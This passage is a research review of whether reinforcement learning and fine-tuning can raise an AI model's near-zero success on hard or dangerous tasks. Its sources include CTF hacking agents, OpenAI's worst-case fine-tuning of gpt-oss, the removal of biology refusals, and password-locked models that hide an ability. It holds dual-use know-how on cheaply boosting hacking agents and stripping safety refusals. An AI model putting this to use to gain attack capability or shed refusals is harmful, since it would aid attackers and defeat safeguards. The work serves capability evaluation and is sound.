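A problem might fail to improve simply because training never produces a success to learn from. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked for problems without that excuse. They took training problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time at first and ran GRPO three times. They called a problem unlearnable if the model had at least one success on it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. The table shows the share of the initially hard problems in each group:

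| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | No success during training | Results differed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22% | 32% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17% | 14% | 47% | 22% |

About half of the consistently classified problems with successes did not improve enough to cross the threshold. To test whether they had too few successes, Chen and colleagues stored correct attempts and reused them so that every group of eight contained exactly one. The learnable problems then improved more slowly, but the gap between them and the others remained. Neither groups of 64 attempts nor fine-tuning on correct solutions closed it. The number of successful groups, which predicted take-off in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' study, may therefore be a poor guide when problems do not share one structure.

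Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns little of general use from its successes on these problems. For each problem, they calculated the direction in which training on the model's correct attempts would change its weights. The directions for the unlearnable problems were unlike those for other problems, so practice on other problems would not help much. The model's correct answers to the unlearnable problems also tended to rest on worse reasoning. In one answer, it found the right volume for a region after describing it as a square with corners at negative coordinates, which the problem had ruled out. Longer training did sharply raise the success rate on some of the unlearnable problems, but performance on other problems fell at the same time, as one would expect if the model were memorising answers.

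In a reply titled *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest of the three models and found that "unlearnable" was too strong a word. The success rate on problems labelled unlearnable rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 for learnable problems. If those speeds held, going from 5% to 50% would take about 1,070 steps rather than the 400 needed for learnable ones. A determined attacker might accept roughly triple the cost, but nobody has shown that the slow problems would keep improving for that long.

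The "unlearnable" label also depended heavily on how the researchers combined their runs. Chen and colleagues' method discards a problem if any run had no successes on it. With five runs, this left 74 unlearnable problems. Discarding a problem only if all five runs had no successes on it left 228, and single runs gave between 145 and 150. Of the 218 problems the original method discarded, 116 had at least one success in a later test with 128 attempts each.

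Much of the instability comes from measuring success rates with too few attempts. Chakma and colleagues calculated how closely two measurements of the same model would agree on which problems fall below 10%. They defined agreement as the number of problems below 10% in both measurements divided by the number below 10% in at least one. Agreement would be 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, and reaching 0.90 would take about 242 attempts. Ten attempts per task, as in Anthropic's test, are therefore too few to sort individual tasks reliably at the test's own boundary.

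The measured difference in training directions was partly an artefact too. Hard problems have fewer correct attempts to average, which makes their directions noisier and so less alike. Easy problems' directions were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable problems, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used eleven correct attempts for every problem. Fewer than half of the unlearnable problems had that many. The cause of the slow learning remains unknown. Missed practice doesn't fully explain it, because about 22% of the unlearnable problems contributed to at least as many training updates as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

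### How averages can be regular when single problems are not

Suppose a model starts at 5% on each of 100 problems, and training raises half of them to 60% and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average rises to 32.5%. If each problem has an independent, even chance of improving, the average on any new set of 100 will usually be within about 3 points of that figure. A developer who had seen one such set could forecast the next set's average quite well, but couldn't tell from the starting rate which problems would improve. With five tasks, the number in Anthropic's 2023 test, the typical error in the average is about 12 points. With one task, the rate after training is equally likely to be 5% or 60%.

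The studies of averages also involved an easier prediction problem. Kang and colleagues compared versions of one model on the same benchmarks after the same RL, so any oddities of particular problems affected every version. Bansal and colleagues compared checkpoints with widely different starting scores, and they mostly predicted final scores, which include the starting scores. Their results are compatible with Duan's because they concern different quantities.

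### Larger models and other subjects

Most of the problem-by-problem evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those that developers test for dangerous capabilities. Larger models might have fewer isolated problems. Chen and colleagues found that extra training on 20 billion selected tokens before RL made the training directions of hard problems more like those of other problems. But Bansal and colleagues compared models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and found that size alone did not increase the gains from RL.

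Nearly all of the RL models that Shan Yang compared had trained almost entirely on mathematics, so their physics scores are a modest test outside it. For the sixteen whose starting models usually finished their answers in time, being right more often raised the physics score by about 3 points on average. But a physics question resembles a mathematics question more than it resembles an attack on a computer network, where a model has to use tools, react to results and avoid mistakes over many steps.

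That difference could make a low success rate either more or less informative. A hidden string in a hacking exercise is much harder to guess than a number, so a rare success there is better evidence of skill. Training may also correct slips in a long attack more easily than it corrects a wrong answer the model gives consistently. But the only attack that works may depend on a flaw found only in the target system.

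## Training on tasks the model never solved in testing

RL with verifiable rewards gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so a task that a model has never solved may pose less risk than one it solves one time in ten. OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A model that scores zero may still have a small chance of success that the test was too short to reveal, in which case ordinary training needs only more attempts. If the chance is so small that no practical number of attempts would produce a success, whoever trains the model has to supply something extra, such as easier tasks, credit for partial progress or part of a solution.

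### Whether RL adds ability or concentrates it

A true success rate of zero would be strong protection if RL could only make a model do reliably what it already does occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and much later work tries to answer them. They gave RL-trained models and their starting models the same mathematics, programming and visual problems and compared the share each solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k). The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts each. The starting models could also solve almost every AIME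 2024 problem that their RL-trained versions solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. Of the six such problems they could judge on AIME 2024, five did. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, so luck probably explains only a small part of the result.

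Even if RL only concentrates existing ability, a score of zero on a typical safety test provides little assurance, because the starting models' extra successes appeared after tens or hundreds of attempts, and there were ten in Anthropic's 2023 test. The problems that models can no longer solve after RL would also matter little to a thief, who could keep the original model and use both. But RL fell far short of making the rare successes reliable. On new competition problems, the trained models' pass@1 stayed at least 42.6 percentage points below the starting model's pass@256 for all six RL algorithms tested.

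*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that sufficiently long RL does extend what a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the evidence in *ProRL* included two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the starting model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* also points out that such results often come from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what produced the gain.

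*AUXSPEC* provides a clearer counterexample from a practical programming task. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which state in the proof language Lean what a correct program must output. Before RL, their 27-billion-parameter model solved 257 of 300 test problems within 256 attempts each. After RL on other problems, it solved 33 of the remaining 43 and failed only one of the 257 it had solved before. The RL model did better with eight attempts per problem than the earlier model had with 256.

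Perhaps the earlier model could have solved those 33 problems once in ten thousand attempts, and RL only made an existing ability more reliable. No finite number of failed attempts can rule this out. Whether the ability was rare or absent hardly matters for a safety test, because the evaluator would have recorded zero successes either way.

### Rare successes that testing missed

Even 128 failures in a row do not show that a problem is out of reach of ordinary training. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed 128 times out of 128. When they retested the model on these problems, it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts. This is consistent with the earlier failures, since a model with a 0.57% chance of success per attempt fails 128 times in a row 48% of the time. Plain RL on the problems then raised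 the average success rate to 13.6%, about 24 times the starting rate. The model was still far from reliable, and it was tested on the same problems it had trained on.

The same thing happens with factual recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used RL to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions directly, with no written reasoning. For about 18% of the training questions, the correct answer had not appeared once in 128 attempts. The researchers trained separate models on equally large sets of questions with different starting rates and compared each gain with the gain from all the data:

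| Correct answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions the model failed in all 128 test attempts were the most useful for training. During training, the model attempted each question many times, so it sometimes produced a correct answer, which RL then reinforced.

The models also improved on questions they had not practised. Among test questions that a model had got wrong when giving its most likely answer, RL corrected 6% to 13% of those it had never solved in 128 attempts, and about 52% of those it had solved 9 to 16 times. The starting success rate predicted gains much better here than on mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues concluded that RL had made stored facts easier to recall and had not taught new ones, because the original models also produced most of the answers when given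 256 attempts.

RL did not consistently improve accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions on which the models started at about 4% to 5%. On Natural Questions, where they started at 21% to 30%, it raised every model's accuracy by more than half. A 0% success rate on one question may therefore be weak evidence that training won't help if the model can answer many similar questions, and stronger evidence if it fails at nearly all of them.

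A model can also have every skill that a task requires and still fail to combine them. Anqi Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but on 150 new problems that required both, none of them succeeded in 64 attempts per problem. Qu then ran RL on each model, and also on versions that had first studied 100 or 300 worked combinations. The table gives success rates before and after RL:

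| Model | No worked examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma scored zero in testing but improved without any worked examples because it could already solve a few of the problems. Anqi Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. The two Qwen models had no such successes, and RL left them at zero even though they had mastered both parts of the task. An evaluator who tests the parts of a dangerous task separately would therefore not learn whether RL can teach a model to combine them, and one who tests only the whole task could miss a success rate high enough for RL to build on.

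### Adding easier tasks

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) looked for ways to train a model on a task it never solves. The model received a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and had to write out the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could not do this.

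Four training methods left the success rate on the large graphs at zero. The first was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The second, VinePPO, estimates the chance of success at each step by finishing the attempt several times from that point, then credits the step by how much it raised that chance. If every continuation fails, the estimate is zero before and after each step, so no step gets credit. The third used a helper model to estimate the value of each step. Even with helper models that solved the large graphs about 65% or 85% of the time, the trained model often ended up repeating characters or words. The fourth rewarded the model for getting at least one success among several attempts. All four methods worked on a small graph with three branches, where the starting success rate was about 20%.

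Changing the training data worked after changes to the algorithm had failed. When half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large graphs as well. With two other kinds of easy graph, the model mastered the easy half of the training set but remained at zero on the hard half. When the easy graphs had two branches, it often explored only two branches of the large graph before answering. When their branches had two nodes, it learned to look the answer up directly and never learned to backtrack. Training on a mix of all the kinds of graph also worked, so a developer would not have needed to know in advance which easy problems would help.

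A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the large ones. Training can therefore raise a success rate from zero even when it doesn't include the task itself. Prakash and Buvanesh limited each experiment to 24 hours on four H100 chips, which would cost at most $192 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed in the Olmo 3 report.

In *POPE*, however, adding easier problems lowered the success rate. Plain RL on the hard mathematics problems reached 13.6%, but only 8.2% when Qu and colleagues added an equal number of easier problems and 2.2% when they added about a thousand. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training concentrates on problems that already earn reward and neglects the rest. In a small trial with one hard problem and one easy one, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one slowed it greatly.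 This may explain why the graph experiment gave a different result, since one search method solves every graph, whereas competition problems have much less in common.

Sun and colleagues found that practice tasks of similar difficulty can differ in how useful they are. They built a benchmark called DELTA, partly from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a programming language that no model had seen before and wrote new families of puzzles for it. In the family they studied most closely, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours. A model that first practised matching colour patterns mastered this family almost completely, but one that first practised reading the colours as binary numbers did not. The two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally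 hard.

### Giving credit for partial progress

The same puzzles gave the clearest case of training from a measured success rate of zero. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. If every puzzle had the same success rate, 12,800 failures would put that rate below about 0.023%, with 95% confidence. RL that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress.

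Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. A program can pass many test cases without containing a general method, so partial credit alone did not teach the model to solve the puzzles. But when the researchers took a model first trained this way and went back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly. The trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

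Each step used 48 puzzles and 16 attempts at each, so the flat stretch included about 346,000 attempts. The delay is consistent with the idea that take-off depends on the number of successful groups. If the success rate averaged 0.01% during the flat stretch, about 35 of the 21,600 groups of 16 attempts would have contained a success, the number that gave even odds of take-off in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' much smaller models. The match may be a coincidence, since the average could have been anywhere below 1%.

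Partial credit did not work on every puzzle. In a harder Manufactoria family, the share of test cases passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that warming up with partial credit works only if the puzzle is not too hard for the model, but they could not say beforehand which puzzles would be too hard.

*AUXSPEC* shows partial credit working on a more realistic task. Its smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, started at a pass@4 of 0.7%. Fine-tuning on 19,500 examples built with the help of other models raised this to 24.3%, and RL raised it to 82.7%. In nearly half of the RL groups for writing specifications, no attempt succeeded completely. So that the model could learn from these groups too, the researchers scored each attempt by where it first failed, for example on whether it compiled and whether it passed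 the tests. These scores separated better attempts from worse ones in 86% of the groups without a complete success.

A poor choice of scores trains the wrong behaviour. A specification that only restates how to compute the answer can pass every test, so Wang and colleagues gave it 0.1 points, less than they gave one that failed some tests. At 0.3 points, training would have encouraged such specifications in groups where nothing better appeared. In a dangerous task, a model rewarded for reaching intermediate stages might likewise learn to reach them in ways that don't help it complete the task.

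### Hints and worked solutions

POPE gives the model part of a known solution as a hint. For each hard problem, it takes a human-written solution and looks for the shortest opening section that lets the starting model finish the problem at least once. It then runs RL on every problem both with and without this hint. The model is trained only to continue from the hint, not to reproduce it. Once the model can finish from a promising partial solution, it needs only to reach a similar point by itself to solve the problem without help.

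The researchers tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat or rephrase the hint. It then did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them. Restating the hint seems to help the model connect the halfway point to the beginning of the problem.

They also compared POPE with plain RL and with two kinds of imitation. All the figures are for the hard training problems, without hints:

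| Training | Success rate | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating the hint followed by the model's own correct ending | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Plain RL | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| RL with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% |

Compared with plain RL, RL with hints raised the success rate by less than two percentage points but pass@16 by nearly ten, so the hints mainly gave the model an occasional success on more problems. The model would still have failed all 16 attempts on more than half of the problems. The benefit carried over to new problems. On HMMT 2025, a university-run competition for high school students, the model's success rate was 29.1% before training, 31.0% after plain RL and 37.8% after RL with hints (POPE).

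The poor results from imitation suggest that having a correct solution may not be enough to train a model to produce it. Qu and colleagues think that human solutions differ too much from the way the model reasons, and that copying them disrupts skills it already has. Solutions from another model can work much better. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, and its pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k they tested. Even they accept that this kind of training, called distillation, gives a model abilities it did not have.

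A few worked solutions, followed by RL, may be enough to help a model solve problems it previously could not. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that boundary, ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process twice. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5.

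Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the trained models left 350 problems unsolved, so these must include 38 that the starting models could solve. Some of the gain may not reflect better mathematics. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, began with a success rate of only 15% on MATH500, less than half of what the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored before its training on one example. Unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain this. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more convincing, because it started at 50% on MATH500 and, after training, solved 53 of the 86 problems it had failed.

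### How far the new skills carry

Reaching 100% on one puzzle family is less alarming if the skill doesn't extend beyond it. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The training set covered six kinds of simulation at the lowest difficulty. The starting model could already solve some of these problems, so training needed no warm-up. The success rate again stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% near step 200.

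On harder versions of the same simulations, the model's success rate was 50% to 75% at the next level of difficulty and 15% to 50% at the level above, then fell to single digits. It did better on new combinations, such as a container that both moved and rotated. On several of these, it solved 60% to 70% of problems, compared with almost none before training. Sun and colleagues think this worked because joining two pieces of simulation code doesn't require a new idea.

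The model failed almost completely at transformative generalisation, where the familiar approach no longer works and the solver needs a different kind of idea. In one test, the starting conditions made a ball repeat the same path forever. The success rate was near zero before training and remained near zero afterwards.

Bouncing balls are a loose analogy for computer attacks, but the pattern suggests which zero success rates further training is more likely to raise. If a model can use each technique but fails to combine them, practice on other combinations might be enough for it to succeed. If the attack depends on a kind of flaw that nobody has described, practice on known flaws might not help at all.

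### Who could supply the missing ingredient

How reassuring a zero success rate on a dangerous task is depends largely on whether someone can obtain the easier tasks, partial credit or solutions that training would need. A zero is less reassuring for hacking, because capture-the-flag exercises come in many levels of difficulty and an attacker can split them into stages with automatic checks. Contestants also often publish their solutions to old exercises, which could serve as hints, as human mathematics solutions did in POPE.

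These materials cover known kinds of problem. For an unpublished flaw in a particular company's system, an attacker would have no solution to take hints from and might not know which easier tasks resembled it. Mixing in every available exercise worked for the star graphs, but in POPE, adding many easier problems nearly wiped out the progress on hard ones. An attacker who could afford only one long training run would therefore face a considerable risk of choosing a bad mixture, while a well-funded group could try several.

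Laboratory work is harder to train for. Published protocols and textbook questions offer plenty of related material, but much of it tests knowledge instead of practical skill. Rewarding partial progress would require checking each step with an expert, an experiment or another model. *AUXSPEC* relied partly on language models as judges, and experts found errors in 10 of the 100 passing specifications they reviewed. The researchers could also run their specifications on test cases, which a judge of laboratory plans could not do.

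The more capable a model is, the harder it is to find a stronger one to teach it. DeepSeek-R1 was far stronger than the model that learned from it, but someone who stole one of the world's most capable models could not download a better one. Commercial models may refuse dangerous requests, and their providers may notice someone collecting thousands of answers. A weaker teacher might still be useful if a verifier can catch its mistakes. In *AUXSPEC*, Kimi-K3, an openly released model, wrote most of the training material, revising rejected work up to 18 times. It wrote an acceptable specification on the first try 43.8% of the time, and the larger trained model ended at 65.7%. But Kimi-K3 was much better at the task than that model was before training, so the experiment does not show whether a model can learn much from a weaker teacher.

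A developer has far more resources than most attackers. It can hire experts to write solutions, divide tasks into stages and use its own unreleased models as teachers. It can also measure how much help a model needs. Anqi Qu proposes giving a model progressively more of the first steps of a known solution and recording how often it completes the rest. A model that finishes a dangerous task after a short hint deserves more concern than one that fails even when given most of the solution, even if both scored zero without help.

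## Fine-tuning tests on cyber and biology evaluations

Two studies from 2025 tried to make language models better at hacking, with different methods and very different results. In May, Wei and colleagues raised an open model's score on capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score, for less than $36 of computing. In August, OpenAI reported almost no improvement in a test that assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. Most of the gain in the first study came from making more attempts, and OpenAI used harder challenges and a model that had already practised extensively with tools.

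### Eight GPU hours on beginners' challenges

Wei and colleagues built an agent around Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, that could run commands and submit answers. They tested it on InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high school students. They dropped ten unsolvable challenges, some because a server had gone offline, then set aside 54 for practice and used the other 36 for testing. With up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt, the agent had an average success rate of 58% on the test challenges.

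A 40% relative gain from 58% means reaching about 81%, but the two percentages measure different things. The 58% is for a single attempt, while the higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The most effective method was prompt refinement. After each failure, the same model read the record of the attempt and wrote a short note for the next one, with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. Wei and colleagues' counts of failed challenges show that ordinary repeated sampling did nearly as well:

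| Attempts per challenge | Solved with repeated sampling | Solved with prompt refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55% |
| 2 | 68% | 69% |
| 5 | 75% | 78% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% |

The difference in the first row is due to chance, since the first attempt has no note to follow. After ten attempts, an unmodified agent had achieved almost the whole 40% gain. Refinement reached that level slightly sooner, but from the second attempt on, its lead stayed below one challenge out of 36. Refinement also did better when each method had eight GPU hours, enough for 33 ordinary attempts per challenge or 15 refined ones.

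Refinement has an advantage because independent attempts don't use what could be learned from earlier failures. An agent that wasted one attempt guessing keys may well do the same on the next, unless it has a note to try something else. The failure records modestly support this explanation. Over ten attempts, the number of challenges on which the agent repeated the same command until it ran out of rounds fell from 0.9 to 0.6 with refinement and from 0.9 to 0.8 with repeated sampling. Formatting errors almost disappeared under both methods.

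### Self-training on 33 successes

Self-training was the only part of the study that changed the model's weights. Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on each of the 54 practice challenges and fine-tuned the model on the 33 successful attempts. The fine-tuning took 4.3 GPU hours, or 7.1 including collecting the attempts and testing the result. The largest gain, the 40% figure, came from prompt refinement, so self-training contributed nothing to it.

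It is unclear whether self-training helped. Wei and colleagues report that a version trained for five passes over the data consistently beat the starting model on the test challenges, but the agent failed an average of 16.2 challenges per run before training, 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. After ten passes, its attempts were also less varied, which lowered its pass@k at larger k, and it got stuck repeating a command on twice as many challenges.

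The study also used two harder sets of challenges, but it reports no self-training results on either. On Cybench, which draws on four more advanced competitions, the agent succeeded in about 6.5% of attempts. On the NYU CTF set, from a university-run competition, it succeeded in about 3.3%. Anthropic's expectation concerns low success rates like these, whereas self-training on InterCode CTF started from a model that already solved more than half of the challenges.

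Collecting successes on the harder sets would still be cheap. Getting 33 successes would take about 510 attempts at a 6.5% success rate, or about 1,000 at 3.3%. If each attempt used as much compute as one on the practice challenges, the total would be 16 or 31 GPU hours, which would cost roughly $70 to $140 at the prices Wei and colleagues used. But many of the successes would probably repeat solutions to the same few challenges, and nobody knows whether training on them would help the model solve the others.

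### Environments that reset and environments that do not

Prompt refinement and repeated sampling both need a target on which failed attempts have no lasting effect, such as a program that the attacker can restart after every mistake. Wei and colleagues call such environments non-stateful. In a stateful environment, such as a login page that locks accounts, the attacker may get only one real attempt.

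An attacker facing a stateful target can still improve the agent beforehand. Self-training is one way, and another is workflow refinement, in which the model repeatedly rewrites the program that controls how the agent plans and uses tools, then tests each version on practice challenges. The attacker can also allow more rounds of commands within the one attempt. The failure counts give the following shares of test challenges solved in a single attempt:

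| Agent | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original, up to 20 rounds | 55% |
| Original, up to 30 rounds | 58% |
| After self-training (five passes) | 53% |
| After workflow refinement (two iterations) | 63% |

The best of these is a relative gain of about 15%, well short of 40%. Workflow refinement helped mainly by removing formatting errors, which had caused almost three failures per run. With only 36 test challenges, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

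Even the single-attempt figures may be too high for a real stateful target. Within one attempt, the agent could submit a wrong flag, learn that it was wrong and try another, whereas a real system might raise an alarm at the first mistake. But Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker could study a target and build a copy to practise on. That would make part of the problem non-stateful, as long as the copy had the same weakness as the target.

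### A seven-figure budget and professional challenges

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had RL expertise, suitable training data and at least $1 million for GPU time, over 27,000 times the budget in Wei and colleagues' study. They trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with OpenAI's own RL software.

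The researchers trained the model for hacking on 264 challenges from high school competitions, university competitions and an unsorted collection. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could run commands and browse the web, but they blocked pages that contained solutions. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below that of o3, a stronger OpenAI model. On five cyber ranges, four of them rated easy, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

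Other methods did no better. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model, a forerunner of o3, first as written and then as reworded by gpt-oss, with almost no gain from either version. They also had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and pick the best one. None of these additions raised the score by more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues then estimated how far repeated sampling alone could go. They fitted the curve

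pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

to the scores on the professional challenges, where p is the success rate for one attempt and α allows for attempts that repeat one another's mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 367 attempts are worth only about 19 independent ones. From the fitted curve, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the set. Like forecasts based on a beta distribution, the formula assumes that no challenge is beyond the model. Wallace and colleagues considered that many attempts feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private, but a likely deterrent to anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

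### Biology scores and refusals

The same team had more success with biology. They trained gpt-oss on biology questions and web-browsing tasks, and rewarded it for complying with requests it would normally refuse. Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool, and some to greater biological ability.

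The effect of refusals was clearest on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it exceeded the expert score of about 20%. Such refusals are easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that existing safety training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

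The model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols was harder to improve. In early tests, the model lagged furthest behind experts on this skill, so the researchers created extra training data for it. The trained model still scored below the experts' 54%. On a separate multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, running the model several times and taking the most common answer did not help.

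OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the original training, so missing knowledge might have explained the remaining gap. To check, the researchers removed refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two models performed about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore see little quick improvement from adding more biology text, although they did not test this directly.

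On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the trained gpt-oss matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing open models the same training, so the gap could be smaller if an attacker trained DeepSeek-R1 just as hard. None of the tests involved laboratory work, so they measure knowledge and planning, not whether someone could carry out the plan.

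### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about hacking comes from how the studies scored the models. Wei and colleagues compared several attempts after the change with one attempt before it. Wallace and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, both before and after training. If they had compared 12 attempts by the trained model with one by the original, they would have reported a gain even if training had no effect.

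The 12-attempt score (pass@12) can also hide real improvement. If training raises the success rate on a challenge from 20% to 90%, pass@12 rises only from 93% to nearly 100%, whereas a rise from 1% to 10% moves it from 11% to 72%. OpenAI's result is therefore evidence against large gains on challenges that the model rarely solved, but the model may have become more reliable on those it already solved fairly often, which would matter to someone with only one chance at a target.

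Difficulty probably matters too. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 rounds per attempt, their agent's success rate rose from 48% to 58% on the high school challenges, but only from 5% to about 6% on Cybench and from 2.6% to 3.4% on the NYU set. The change thus helped much more on easy challenges, at least in percentage points. OpenAI's study has no comparable figure for easy challenges after training, because the researchers had used them for training.

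Wallace and colleagues favour another explanation, that gpt-oss had already learned most of what such training could teach. Its original training included extensive RL on tasks that required tools. It never refused in the hacking tests, and browsing helped it little. Even after training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found useful information by browsing in only 4%. Wei and colleagues' model, by contrast, still failed challenges because of formatting errors that a better workflow could prevent.

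But some of gpt-oss's other failures seem fixable. It misjudged how long commands would take, abandoned promising approaches and had trouble reading the output of its tools. If such slips make a model fail, one might expect practice on 264 challenges to make it more reliable. Perhaps the practice set was too small or too different from the professional challenges, a limitation that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The slips may also have been symptoms of a deeper problem, with the model giving up or guessing when it could not find a good next step. Neither study trained the same model with and without earlier practice at using tools, so the explanation that such practice matters is plausible but untested.

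The biology results are the best evidence that the reason for a low score matters. OpenAI's tests all used the same team, starting model and assumed budget. After fine-tuning, the score that had been zero because of refusals rose above the expert level, but the score for finding errors in protocols did not.

### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

In real models, it is hard to know whether training has revealed an ability or created one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding the ability themselves. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the ability came back. The tasks were harmless, including programming, competition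 mathematics and explaining errors in code.

On tasks with long answers, training the model many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a full solution. A model that appears weak on a dangerous task could therefore perform well after training on one example, if it already has the ability.

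When the researchers had locked both programming and mathematics in one model, training on good examples from one subject also restored performance in the other, even when the two subjects had different passwords. Training on subjects that had never been locked restored less performance, which suggests that practice on an unrelated task may not reveal a hidden ability.

The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they did better than Llama but often fell well short of their performance with the password. More of these answers did not close the gap. The researchers warn that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If a new model is much more capable than its teacher, its score after training on the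 teacher's answers can understate its ability.

Without demonstrations, recovery depended on how often the locked model succeeded. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of self-training, each time sampling 640 attempts from the model and fine-tuning it on the best 64. The 32,000 attempts restored most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. They restored much less in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random text, RL could not recover the ability at all.

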